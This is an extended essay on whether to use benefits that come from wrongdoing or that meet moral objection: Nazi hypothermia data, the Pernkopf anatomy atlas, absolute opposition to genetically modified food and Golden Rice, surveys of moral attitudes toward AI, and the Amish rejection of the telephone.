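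Pozos defends the data by pointing out that Holzlöhner and Finke were trained scientists, that the report listed Holzlöhner as its main author, and that journals in 1942 accepted small studies without statistics. He adds that the air force needed the truth. These points may clear Holzlöhner of incompetence by the standards of his time, but a person designing a survival suit needs accurate numbers, and meeting 1942 standards doesn't ensure accuracy. Pozos makes a stronger argument when he notes that later researchers, who cooled volunteers only mildly, confirmed two of the findings, that body contact warms people poorly and that a modest amount of alcohol does not change how fast they cool.

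This confirmation also makes the Dachau data less necessary. In a later article, *Ethics in scientific communication*, Berger (1994) calls the data worthless and objects to scientists who accept that the whole project was flawed but still endorse parts of it. He also complains that scientists had endorsed the study for almost fifty years without examining it, often copying citations from one another. His objection to endorsing any part is too strict, since a bad study can contain a true result. But researchers can check the Dachau findings, and therefore replace them, at temperatures that volunteers can safely reach. The data would add much only at lower temperatures, where researchers cannot check them. Berger seems mostly right about these particular experiments.

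#### Bad conduct and bad data

The ethicist Lynn Gillam argues in The Conversation that the quality of data depends on the study's design and analysis, whatever the scientist's character, and that some Nazi data are sound enough to use. Her example is the hypothermia data, which Berger considers worthless. But her general point does not depend on that example. Even if Berger is right, Relman can still be wrong to infer from the cruelty of the experiments that the data are worthless.

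The cruelty of an experiment can still be evidence that its results are unreliable. Prisoners are often ill, a doctor who answers to Himmler has reason to report success, and nobody can decently repeat a lethal experiment. But these problems need checking in each case, and a careful murderer with healthy victims could avoid most of them. A critic who objected to the Dachau data only because they were false would have no grounds to object to using that murderer's data.

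Pozos's final position shows that someone can think the data are good and still object to using them on ethical grounds. He spends several pages defending the data against Berger, who would not use them because he thinks they are bad. But Pozos also concludes that nobody should use them as a scientific benchmark, because doing so treats the dead as physiological specimens and reinforces the Nazi idea that some people are worth less than others.

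In the late 1980s, the EPA mixed the question of whether Nazi data was useful with the question of whether using it was ethical. Its consultants wanted to use the results of a Nazi experiment on phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics and pesticides. A doctor had exposed 52 French prisoners to the gas, killing four. Twenty-two EPA scientists signed a letter against using the results, and the agency's head, Lee Thomas, agreed. Cohen reports moral protests as well as complaints that the experimenter had not recorded the victims' weight or sex. Better records would have answered the complaints about missing data but not the moral protests.

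### The Pernkopf atlas

The usefulness of the Pernkopf atlas is harder to dismiss. Eduard Pernkopf was an anatomist and committed Nazi who removed Jewish staff and political opponents from the Vienna medical school while he was its dean. His *Topographical Anatomy of Man* contains about 800 paintings of dissected bodies, and several generations of surgeons admired their detail. The painter Erich Lepier sometimes added a swastika to his signature, and the publisher airbrushed the swastikas out of later editions.

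*Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Yee, Zubovic and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the atlas's history became known. Under pressure from two North American doctors and from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, the University of Vienna began an inquiry in 1997. It found that the anatomy institute had received at least 1,377 bodies of executed people between 1938 and 1945. More than half of the executions in the city were political, and "high treason" covered anything from active opposition to minor crimes. Forty-one of the plates certainly depict executed people, and nobody knows whether about 350 others painted in those years do too.

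The wrong behind the Pernkopf atlas differs from that of the Dachau hypothermia experiments, because nobody executed prisoners in order to paint them. The Nazi courts would have executed them anyway, and Austrian anatomists had long had a legal claim to such bodies. Andreas Vesalius, whose 1543 book founded modern anatomy, also dissected executed criminals, and hardly anyone proposes discarding his findings. But Pernkopf served the regime that carried out the executions and accepted the bodies it sent him.

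#### An operation on a knee

Yee and colleagues describe a 50-year-old American woman who had undergone several knee operations. She rated her pain 9 out of 10 and said she would consider amputation. Her surgeon, who had 30 years' experience, set out to free the saphenous nerve, which runs down the inner thigh, and to cut out damaged nerve tissue. The surgeon could not find the nerve, which lay beneath a sheet of tissue. Smaller nerves that run the same way are easy to mistake for it.

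The surgeon paused the operation, but stopping for good would have left the patient in pain. Nobody at the hospital had more experience with the procedure, and the ordinary atlases showed the region in less detail than Pernkopf's. Andrew Yee emailed the relevant Pernkopf plates to his co-author Susan Mackinnon, and the team completed the operation. The patient was free of pain for the first time in many years.

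This is a single case, reported by people who use the atlas, and the surgeon might have found the nerve without it. Still, the case is hard to dismiss, because the atlas helped the surgeon find the nerve when the next best book apparently did not.

#### What surgeons think

*Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas* (Yee, Coombs and colleagues, 2019) surveyed members of a nerve surgery society and a teaching platform to find out how common such cases are, and received 182 responses. A similar survey, *Oral and maxillofacial surgeons' assessment of the role of Pernkopf's atlas* (2020), covered surgeons who operate on the mouth, jaw and face.

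| | Nerve surgeons | Mouth, jaw and face surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 182 | 181 |
| Aware of the atlas | 59% | 49% |
| Currently using it | 13% | 9% |
| Comfortable using it, knowing its history | 69% | 42% |
| Uncomfortable | 15% | 33% |
| Undecided | 17% | 25% |

Both surveys then listed proposed conditions for ethical use, such as disclosure and remembrance. About three-quarters of the uncomfortable and undecided respondents said these would make them comfortable, which would bring the total who are comfortable to roughly 93 per cent of the nerve surgeons and 85 per cent of the others. Surgeons who chose to respond may like the atlas more than their colleagues do, and feeling comfortable with a practice does not make it permissible. Still, the answers suggest that many of the doubters object mainly to careless or ignorant use.

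The Medical University of Vienna, which has owned most of the surviving paintings since 2019, takes the low usage as a sign that surgeons can manage without the atlas. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 41 per cent of the nerve surgeons had never heard of the book. About 22 per cent of those who had heard of it were using it, even though it had been out of print since 1994.

The university's other reasons are better. It trains thousands of surgeons and other practitioners a year on donated bodies, and it argues that no picture can match this because nerves branch differently in different people. If a surgeon cannot find a nerve, the patient's may be unusual, and a painting of the usual arrangement could mislead. The Pernkopf plate used in the nerve survey to show the atlas's superiority depicts a rare variation of a nerve in the thigh. The university expects the atlas's medical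 value to keep declining and treats the paintings mainly as historical documents, but it accepts that a surgeon who really needs the atlas for a particular patient should use it.

#### The Vienna Protocol

Joseph Polak, a Boston rabbi and co-author of the knee case, drew up the best-known conditions for using the atlas. His *Vienna Protocol* is a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. Jewish law forbids desecrating a corpse or benefiting from one, but the duty to save a life overrides nearly every prohibition, except those on murder, idolatry and certain sexual acts. Polak also gives weight to the atlas's use of paintings, which are further removed from the dead than tissue or photographs would be.

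He concludes that a surgeon may use the atlas to save a life, provided users know its history and honour the victims. If the atlas were certain to save even one life, using it would probably be a duty.

Read strictly, the protocol would not have allowed the knee operation, because the patient was in agony but not dying. Yee and colleagues say that the case met the criteria, so they must be reading "saving a life" broadly. Polak and the physician Michael Grodin have warned against stretching the phrase. I think the broad reading is more humane, since it would be hard to explain to a woman why she should lose her leg out of respect for the dead. But it gives up the clear limit that made the protocol attractive, and users of the atlas would need to say what else counts as saving a life.

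### Whether use wrongs anyone

Opponents most often argue that using the results dishonours the victims. It can still hurt survivors and relatives, though the dead are beyond injury. Susan Vigorito, whom Josef Mengele experimented on at Auschwitz when she was three, disliked the word "data" and said that she was the real data. Pozos reports that relatives feared use would look like support for Nazi ideas, although a few Dachau survivors thought it permissible.

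Gillam answers the charge of dishonour by asking what a society owes to people it has failed to protect. Her answer includes recognising that they were wronged, punishing the culprits, compensating survivors, and not forgetting or whitewashing what happened. If a society has broadly done these things, she thinks it may use the data openly. She notes that murder victims sometimes become organ donors and that nobody finds this inappropriate.

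The organ comparison helps less than it seems to, because somebody consents to the donation. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) sets out the objection that using the results extends the original wrong, since it again treats people as a means without asking them. The paper also discusses a proposal by Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's own life and would give control of the data to survivors, relatives or other representatives. This is the best version of the objection from dishonour, because it identifies who has been wronged and what would put it right. In many countries a family can refuse to donate a dead relative's organs even though a patient will die without them, so a large benefit does not obviously remove the need to ask, although for most of the people in the atlas nobody knows whom to ask.

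Some supporters of use make the equally doubtful claim that saving patients gives the victims' suffering a meaning. A 1998 report, reprinted in the American Medical Association's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), notes that both this argument and its opposite, that use prolongs the evil, assume that later events can change the moral significance of earlier ones. Farahani and Janhonen add that supporters who argue this way value the victims for their service as research subjects, which is uncomfortably close to how the Nazis valued them. Surgeons don't need this argument, because helping the patient is reason enough for use.

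#### Softening the horror

Another worry is that routine use makes the crimes look ordinary. It did so for about thirty years, while scientists cited the results from Dachau without mentioning the camp. But avoiding the results can have the same effect. The American Medical Association warns that people may mistake silence for a denial that the experiments took place. Even rejecting the data can involve publicizing them. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to Relman's journal, complained that the journal had printed the data in Berger's article to justify banning them. The worry is therefore mostly a reason to be open about the source. A surgeon who tells students whose bodies the Pernkopf plates may depict does more to preserve knowledge of the crime than one who has never heard of the atlas.

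#### Encouraging the next experiment

Citations are one of the few rewards scientists get for research, so refusing to cite unethical work might discourage abuse. Henry Beecher, a Harvard doctor who exposed unethical American research in the 1960s, compared this refusal to the rule that courts exclude unconstitutionally obtained evidence. Cohen replies that the Nazi doctors are dead or too old to practise, and that the threat would not stop anyone who experiments because a government pays or orders him to. The second objection applies well to Dachau, because Himmler wanted to get pilots back in the air and would not have cared what the editors of foreign journals thought.

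The argument is much stronger against a wrong that is still going on. Pozos imagines a dictatorship that tests nerve gas antidotes on prisoners, killing 20, and an American military doctor who receives the report. If armies use such reports, the dictatorship has something to trade and may kill more prisoners. Critics of generative AI similarly say that using a model rewards a company for how it gathered its training data.

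#### Profiting from a wrong

The last objection is that anyone who uses the atlas shares responsibility for the crime. Farahani and Janhonen borrow a Catholic distinction between close and remote cooperation in evil, which the Vatican has applied to vaccines made with fetal cell lines. They think a patient who benefits from Nazi data would not be an active collaborator, but a researcher who knowingly chose to use the data probably would be.

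It is hard to see how the surgeon could have cooperated in 2018 with a killing that ended by 1945, and the money for a second-hand copy of the atlas goes to a bookseller. The forms of complicity that Farahani and Janhonen name, flattering a wrongdoer and failing to denounce him, depend on what the user says about the crime, and she can denounce it.

She still profits from it, however. Cohen tests this with a case in which a doctor has murdered a donor by cutting out his heart, and another patient will die without it. Cohen says the doctor must transplant the heart, since throwing it away would let a second person die and bring nobody back. The recipient benefits from the murder but did not commit it. She may well owe the dead man's family something, though, such as the truth about how she survived. People who benefit from a past wrong seem more likely to owe something of this kind than to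 share the guilt.

### If the benefit grows or a substitute appears

*The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that using the results of past unethical research is required when the benefit is large enough. Farahani and Janhonen would also permit use for life-threatening conditions, provided that it is expected to add a minimum number of years of healthy life and that a board including victims' representatives approves. If the atlas could save a thousand people a year, the distress of victims' relatives and the risk of making the crimes seem less horrific would probably not outweigh that benefit.

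The risk that using a crime's results will encourage similar crimes grows with their usefulness, so a cure for cancer would pose a far greater risk than a doubtful cooling curve. The objection that nobody asked the victims does not depend on the benefit. Someone who treats it as an absolute constraint would refuse even the cancer cure, unlike someone who allows exceptions to avert catastrophe.

The availability of a substitute matters much more, because the case for use depends on there being no other way to help the patient. Once a substitute exists, the only reason left is convenience. The American Medical Association requires doctors to replace tainted data wherever ethical research can achieve the same ends, and allows exceptions only for validated, irreplaceable data without which people would certainly die. In a 1998 report, the association judged modern photographs and computer models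 to be already better than Pernkopf's atlas, but it also mistakenly described the atlas as a collection of photographs from Nazi experiments, which casts doubt on the comparison.

People who say they cannot do without the atlas therefore have a particular reason to help replace it, and Yee and colleagues agree that surgery needs a better one. Anyone making a replacement would have to be careful about what they copied, because even the existing alternatives are not all independent of Pernkopf. Lepier, the painter with the swastika in his signature, copied a number of Pernkopf's plates for the Sobotta atlas, which Yee and colleagues list as a standard alternative.

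## Genetically modified food: opposition said to hold whatever the benefits

When psychologists asked Americans about genetically modified food, nearly half said it should be illegal however great its benefits. By contrast, most surgeons with doubts about the Pernkopf atlas said they would use it under the right conditions.

If these people mean what they say, they keep their moral objection completely separate from their judgement of usefulness. They need not deny that a modified crop works, because they would object either way. Whether they do mean it is less clear, and psychologists have argued about it for ten years.

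### The survey question

Genetic modification means changing an organism's genes directly in a laboratory instead of by breeding, often by inserting a gene from another species. Major scientific bodies hold that eating modified crops is no riskier than eating conventional ones. But in a 2015 Pew survey, only 37 per cent of American adults thought that modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of the members of a large scientific association.

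The psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin suspected that many opponents were not weighing risks and benefits at all. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, describe an online survey from the summer of 2013 that matched the US population on age, gender and income. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check, such as people who disagreed that they would rather eat fruit than paper, which left 859 participants. Each of them agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

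1. I do not oppose this.
2. It "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
3. Allowing some of it is just as wrong as allowing twice as much.
4. It would still be wrong in a country where nobody thought so.

People who rejected the first statement and accepted the second counted as absolute opponents. The researchers excluded 56 people who gave the incoherent answer of accepting both. Of the rest, 64 per cent opposed genetic engineering. Absolute opponents made up 71 per cent of those opposed and 46 per cent of the whole sample. The researchers now call this view consequence-insensitive opposition, which is a better name because it describes what people said and leaves open whether they would stick to it.

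The figure does not depend much on the wording of the second statement. According to the study's supplement, *Absolute Opposition to GM*, absolute opponents made up 52 per cent of the sample when the researchers defined them by the third statement and 50 per cent when they used the fourth.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin's (2025) *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* extended the work to France and Germany, with 1,599 participants across the three countries. The first three rows below come from their 2019 conference talk on the comparison, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, and the last comes from the 2025 article.

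| | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not oppose it | 35% | 17% | 9% |
| Oppose it, but not whatever the benefits | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Oppose it whatever the benefits | 53% | 73% | 85% |
| Consequence-insensitive share of opponents | 81.3% | 87.4% | 93.1% |

In France, then, only about one opponent in fifteen left room for a large enough benefit to change the verdict.

### Whether people mean it

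It is easy to agree with a sweeping statement. In the 2013 survey, 72 per cent of participants also said that fishing methods that kill dolphins should be prohibited whatever the benefits. It is hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of Americans would let a village starve to save a dolphin. More likely, they pictured tuna boats and used the question to say that they strongly opposed killing dolphins.

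Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, press this objection by asking readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Everyone says yes, and nobody can imagine what the benefits would be. But people object mainly because child prostitution harms children, so their answer hardly shows that they don't care about harm. Similarly, Gray and Schein argue, a person who thinks modified food causes cancer cannot seriously consider a world in which it is wonderful. Her answer is a guess about how she would react to a situation she doesn't believe is possible.

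Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Among absolute opponents, who said that risks didn't matter, judgement of the risks predicted support for strict government regulation of modified food better than anything else did. The standardised coefficient was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection. It was 0.41 for the other opponents, so the connection was, if anything, stronger among absolute opponents. If they really ignored consequences, it should have been weak. Gray and Schein add that they could not find any pamphlet, book or website that condemned modified food while admitting its benefits.

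This is a good argument against taking the survey answers literally, but the reanalysis proves less than it seems to. The regulations included labels and years of safety testing as well as bans, and of course people who see more risk want more testing. One of the four "risks" was that modified crops would give big corporations too much power over small farmers. That is a harm, but it is also the kind of political complaint people have in mind when they say their objection isn't about safety.

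Scott et al.'s best reply is a point they had already raised, that perceived harm can result from moral opposition as well as cause it. They thought that disgust at modified food raises people's estimates of the risk, so a statistical model that compares the effects of risk and disgust will attribute some of disgust's effect to perceived risk. When they allowed for this, disgust had a total effect of 0.34 on support for restrictions, still well below the 0.55 for risk. Disgust may also be the wrong word. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) argue that people mostly feel worry and suspicion about modified food.

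The later survey by Inbar and colleagues gives some evidence against the charge that this absolutism is empty. Opponents who said they would reject modified food whatever its benefits were less willing than other opponents to eat it and more willing to campaign against it. This shows that they care more, but not that they would still object if a benefit were proven, because people who simply believed the food was poisonous would behave the same way.

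#### Ignoring benefits and ignoring evidence

Scott et al. concluded that many opponents "profess to be evidence insensitive". Within days, the philosopher Dan Hicks objected in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016), where he pointed out that the researchers never asked people for their reasons or showed them any evidence. They asked whether people's opposition depended on the size of the benefits and risks, but it could depend on many other things. A person might think that consumers have a right to know what they are eating, or care about who gets the benefits or whether companies or voters make the decisions.

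Evidence is relevant to all of these objections. If someone objects because shops sell modified food without labels, showing her a label might satisfy her, though a doubled harvest would not. It is a mistake to call her insensitive to evidence, because she is open to evidence that addresses her objection.

The little testing that exists fits this reading. In a pilot study, Scott et al. had 355 online workers rate ten arguments for modified food, including one about preventing blindness and one about world hunger. Some workers rated the arguments before answering the four questions and others afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29 per cent in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. The difference could be due to chance, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect. In the 2019 talk, the researchers reported that when they countered opponents' own arguments, attitude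 change ranged from 9 to 31 per cent depending on the argument. According to the talk's title, opposition "responds specifically to moral countering". If that is right, opponents can be persuaded, but the industry has been using the wrong arguments.

The wording of the question also affects how absolute people's opposition appears. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or an AI primary-school teacher, and then had them complete a sentence about what would reverse their decision. Almost nobody wrote that nothing would change their mind. People mostly reasoned about costs and benefits. They appealed to rules most often for the AI teacher, the least popular system, about which one participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary". An unfinished sentence encourages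 people to supply a condition, just as the phrase "no matter how great the benefits" encourages them to refuse one. Most opponents' willingness to reconsider probably lies somewhere between the two results.

Some people who say they would oppose genetically modified food whatever its benefits may be refusing to engage with the question. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing, discusses what psychologists call taboo trade-offs, choices that people won't even consider because they find them morally repugnant. A mother who is asked how much money she would want for her child will rightly be offended rather than name a very high price. Her reaction is strong evidence of her relationship with her child, but it is a poor guide to how she reasons when she has to choose between a safer school and a bigger house.

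### Why risk and benefit pull against each other

Even people who mean to keep their judgements separate may fail, because their feelings about a technology influence everything they believe about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues noticed that the riskier people consider things like pesticides or nuclear power, the less useful they tend to consider them. If anything, one would expect actual risks and benefits to rise together, since societies have little reason to put up with something dangerous unless it does a lot of good.

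Slovic's group proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling of like or dislike, which they called the affect heuristic. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this in two experiments, published in 2000. In one, participants rated technologies under time pressure, which limits analysis and increases reliance on feeling, and the inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings grew stronger. In the other, participants rated a technology such as nuclear power, read a short text about it, and rated it again. Each version of the text described either the benefits or the risks, as either high or low. Ratings of whatever the text left out tended to shift as well. For example, people who read that nuclear power had high benefits tended to see it as safer afterward.

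A person who learns that a technology is very beneficial might reasonably guess that competent people have worked to make it safe. But a general habit of linking usefulness with safety undermines the argument on both sides. A company that advertises its product's usefulness will make the product seem less harmful without producing any evidence that it is. A campaigner who persuades people that something is dangerous will also make it seem useless, so if it turns out to work, they may conclude that she was wrong about the danger too.

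Moral judgement can distort factual judgement in much the same way. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments and describes mental defences by which people turn claims they find morally wrong into claims they consider factually wrong. Relman did something like this when he dismissed the Dachau data because of how the doctors had obtained it.

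The survey on modified food is a partial exception. Judged risk and judged benefit were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, and people who rated the benefits highly supported restrictions almost as strongly as people who didn't. Many participants could apparently accept that modified crops raise yields and still want them restricted, which is the separation that Gray and Schein couldn't find in the pamphlets. But the results may also reflect the wording of the benefit scale, whose labels ran up to "extremely consequential", since something can be extremely consequential without being good.

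### The same questions about AI

Inbar later joined a group, led by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, that applied the measure to AI. The first of four parts of their study, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines on AI contained about as much of it as headlines on modified food and vaccines, and the amount in AI headlines surged after the launch of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines are evidence of what editors print, though, and ordinary readers may moralize AI less.

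They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opponents were a minority for every use, from 6 to 44 per cent, but most of them, like the opponents of modified food, said that no benefit would change their minds, that the amount made no difference, and that the use would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. Attitudes to the different uses were so closely correlated that a single underlying score described them best. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral sentiment, because someone who weighed the risks and benefits of each use separately should dislike some and welcome others. That is plausible, but one shared belief could produce the same pattern. A person who distrusts the companies that make AI has a reason, and not obviously a bad one, to distrust all of their products.

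When the researchers asked for reasons, the people with moral objections usually gave practical ones. They may have been rationalising, or they may have been tactful, offering practical reasons because they expected others to dismiss moral ones.

The fourth part is the most valuable because it measured behaviour. The researchers went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days after the surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. AI use was 42 per cent lower for each standard deviation of additional moral opposition in the earlier surveys. (A standard deviation is roughly the distance from an average person to someone more opposed than five-sixths of the sample.) Gray and Schein had dismissed absolutism as something people merely report about themselves, but here those reports predicted that people would give up a real advantage. Opponents may also have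 had less practice with AI or less faith in it, so moral conviction may not explain all of the difference.

Opposition of this kind is less common for AI than for modified food, though the two surveys offered different answer options. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Of the respondents, 26.5 per cent agreed (7.1 per cent strongly), 49.5 per cent disagreed, and 24 per cent chose a middle option, which the survey on modified food hadn't offered.

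Hicks had complained that nobody looks for absolutism among a technology's supporters. Eom and colleagues at least asked about supporters' moral convictions. Slightly more people, 26.7 per cent, agreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI, and 35.6 per cent thought it would be irresponsible not to create it, given the potential benefits.

### A principled objector would give the same answers

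These studies do not show that the opponents are unreasonable. Suppose a survey had asked about lethal experiments on prisoners. Anyone who accepts even one absolute constraint would say that such experiments should be prohibited whatever the benefits, and that they would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved. Those answers would classify the person as an absolutist, and they are also the right answers. Scott et al. mention that many people would ban the sale of human organs even if a market left everyone better off on average. Those people may be mistaken, but showing that would require an argument about organs and poverty, which the survey result does not provide.

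The third statement is different because hardly any moral theory implies that allowing some of a wrong is as bad as allowing twice as much. Two murders are worse than one. A person who agrees with the statement may only mean that neither amount is acceptable, but if she means it literally, she has a feeling about the subject that her principles don't explain.

The survey questions can show that people object whatever the benefits, but not whether they are right to. Such an objection may be a sound principle or a prejudice, and people have held both equally firmly. Many people once opposed interracial marriage out of disgust, for example, whatever they were told about its consequences. Telling a principle from a prejudice requires asking what makes the thing wrong, if not its effects. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) takes this approach to her own findings in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is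 AI One of Them?* She accepts that it could be reasonable to treat AI as non-negotiable, then asks whether it is.

The reasons given for opposing modified food whatever its benefits are fairly weak. The objection that it is unnatural applies to most of what humans eat, including seedless grapes. The right to know what is in one's food is a much better reason, but it supports labels rather than a ban. Objections to corporate control can be excellent, but only where a company controls the seed.

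### Golden Rice

A person who refuses to eat modified food bears the consequences herself, but the survey asked about prohibition, which imposes them on other people. The usual example is Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a pigment the body converts into vitamin A. Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene. Children who eat mainly rice can develop vitamin A deficiency, which damages their eyes and leaves them less able to survive infections such as measles. The World Health Organization has long estimated that between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year, and that about half of them die within twelve months.

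Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, report opponents' complaint that engineered crops serve only the economic interests of multinational firms. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who worked at universities in Zurich and Freiburg, announced the first version of Golden Rice in 2000. Most of the complaint doesn't apply to this crop, because public institutes breed the rice and small farmers in poor countries pay no royalty for the trait. Opposition continued anyway, which led Scott et al. to conclude that dislike of corporations can't fully explain it.

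#### Whether it would work

The first version contained so little beta-carotene that a child would have had to eat an unrealistic amount of rice. In 2005 scientists at Syngenta produced one with up to 23 times as much. A small study of American adults, published in 2009, found that the body turned roughly four units of beta-carotene from the rice into one unit of vitamin A, a very good rate for a plant food. A study of Chinese schoolchildren who ate the rice, published in 2012, concluded that a bowl could supply about 60 per cent of a child's daily vitamin A requirement.

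The journal retracted the Chinese study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper ethical approval and consent, and the families had not been clearly told that the rice was genetically modified. A review at Tufts University, where the lead researcher worked, had found these failings but no sign of false data. The wrong was far less serious than what happened at Dachau, but supporters face the same awkward choice of whether to cite a result that seems sound but was obtained unethically.

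Nobody has yet shown that growing the rice reduces vitamin A deficiency in a whole community. Beta-carotene breaks down in storage, and the body needs some fat to absorb it, which the poorest children may not get. When American regulators accepted the rice as safe in 2018, they noted that it contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on the packet, given how little rice Americans eat. The International Rice Research Institute, which helped develop the crop, expects it to meet 30 to 50 per cent of a young child's average requirement in countries where people eat rice every day.

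Usefulness also depends on the next best option, as it did with leaded petrol. Health workers can give children a high-dose vitamin A capsule every few months, and manufacturers can add the vitamin to oil or flour. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without any Golden Rice, but it later rose again. Capsule programmes also need money and staff every year, whereas farmers can save Golden Rice seed and replant it. The rice would probably help most where the capsules don't reach.

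#### What the delay cost

In the best-known estimate, *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that delaying Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India alone over the previous decade. Such totals depend heavily on assumptions. An earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that vitamin A deficiency caused the loss of 2.3 million healthy life-years in India each year, and that Golden Rice could prevent 9 to 59 per cent of that loss, depending mainly on how many people ate the rice and how well it worked.

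It is harder to say who caused the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman assume in their calculation that India could have had the rice early in the 2000s, before the improved version existed. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not the main obstacle. Breeders had struggled to move the trait into local varieties without losing yield, and farmers won't grow a rice that yields less, however healthy it is. Supporters reply that fear of modified crops made every step slower and more expensive, because regulators demanded tests they would never require of a conventional plant.

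Both accounts can be partly right, but even if opposition caused only a tenth of the loss that Wesseler and Zilberman estimate, that is still 140,000 years of life. Someone who opposes the rice on principle can't dismiss this loss by saying that consequences don't count. Most people who accept moral constraints think that killing a child is worse than failing to save one, but a campaigner who stops a farmer from planting the rice can't say that she is merely not saving anybody, because she is stopping someone else from helping. She needs a reason strong enough to justify that to the children's parents, and the claim that the rice is unnatural isn't strong enough.

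#### The Philippines

The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to allow its commercial planting. Farmers planted small amounts the following year. A network of farmers and scientists called MASIPAG, together with Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others, asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In April 2023 the court issued a writ of *kalikasan*, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. In April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a modified aubergine, citing the lack of scientific certainty about their effects.

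The petitioners had won by arguing about risk, and the court ordered the agencies to stop until they had proved the crops safe and met the legal requirements. It did not hold that modified crops are wrong whatever their benefits. Someone who opposes the crops regardless of consequences should be only half satisfied with that ruling, since the ban would end once those conditions were met. Until then, a child short of vitamin A would go without the rice, just as under a ban based on principle.

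## The Amish and the telephone: declining a tool because of what its convenience does

The opponents of Golden Rice won in court by arguing that nobody had proved it safe. The Old Order Amish, a Protestant people in North America who dress plainly and travel by horse and buggy, usually accept that a device works and ask instead what would happen to their community if everybody had one. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes an Amish man who holds a patent and runs a workshop full of modern machine tools, but wants no mobile phone for himself or his family. He already knows that phones are useful, so hearing it again would not change his mind.

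### How a church district decides

In 2015, when Nolt was writing, more than 300,000 Amish lived in 31 US states and eastern Canada. They have no national headquarters. Their nearly 2,200 church districts, each a congregation of roughly 16 to 20 households, set their own rules, so districts may differ in what they allow.

The rules make up the Ordnung, a code of conduct that districts almost always pass on by word of mouth. Members review it twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop cannot decide for the district, but he manages the agenda and can delay a change he dislikes. In *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003) connects the code with *Gelassenheit*, the ideal of giving way to God, the church and other people. Anyone who joins promises to keep the Ordnung for life.

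Districts do much of their deciding between reviews. A member starts using a new tool, the neighbours talk about it, and after some months or years the district either gets used to it or asks the member to stop. Members have most room to experiment where the old rules are vague. For instance, a district may confirm its ban on telephones in the house without saying how far from the house a telephone has to be. According to CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, the Amish also treat other Americans as an experiment that shows what a device does to a society.

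Amish districts often let members use things they may not own. A man may hire a neighbour to drive him to town, for example, but he may not keep a car. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* quotes the sociologist Donald Kraybill, who explains that the ban on owning cars is meant to keep travel local and the community face-to-face. A man who has to ask for a lift, pay for it and wait will go to town less often than one who owns a car.

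### The telephone in Lancaster County

Between 1898 and 1912, promoters founded 14 telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, home of the oldest Amish settlement in North America. Local newspapers told farmers that a telephone would bring them market prices, save them trips to town and let families talk over the day's events without travelling. One paper added that in sickness and emergencies it "renders a divine service". Some Amish families installed telephones. An opponent conceded in a tract that the telephone "seems to be handy in many ways", but called it a sinful network.

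Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* includes an Old Order man's account of what happened next. Two women were talking about a third on a party line, which several households shared, and the third woman picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. In 1910 the families disconnected their service, but some members refused, and the dispute contributed to a split in which a fifth of the church's members left. The group that left, later called the Beachy Amish, says that the telephone mattered less than its own unwillingness to practise shunning, which means avoiding people the church has expelled.

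Church leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, brought members into contact with outsiders, and encouraged pride. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* summarises Zimmerman Umble's own explanation that a call takes conversation out of its setting and so weakens visiting, the custom through which the Amish keep up their shared standards. A caller does not see the face, clothes and silences that a visitor would.

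The gossip and the loss of visiting are different problems. A telephone company could have fixed the first by giving each house a private line, so that the third woman would not have overheard the conversation. But a private line would not have prevented the loss of visiting, and would have made it harder for the community to know what its members were saying to each other.

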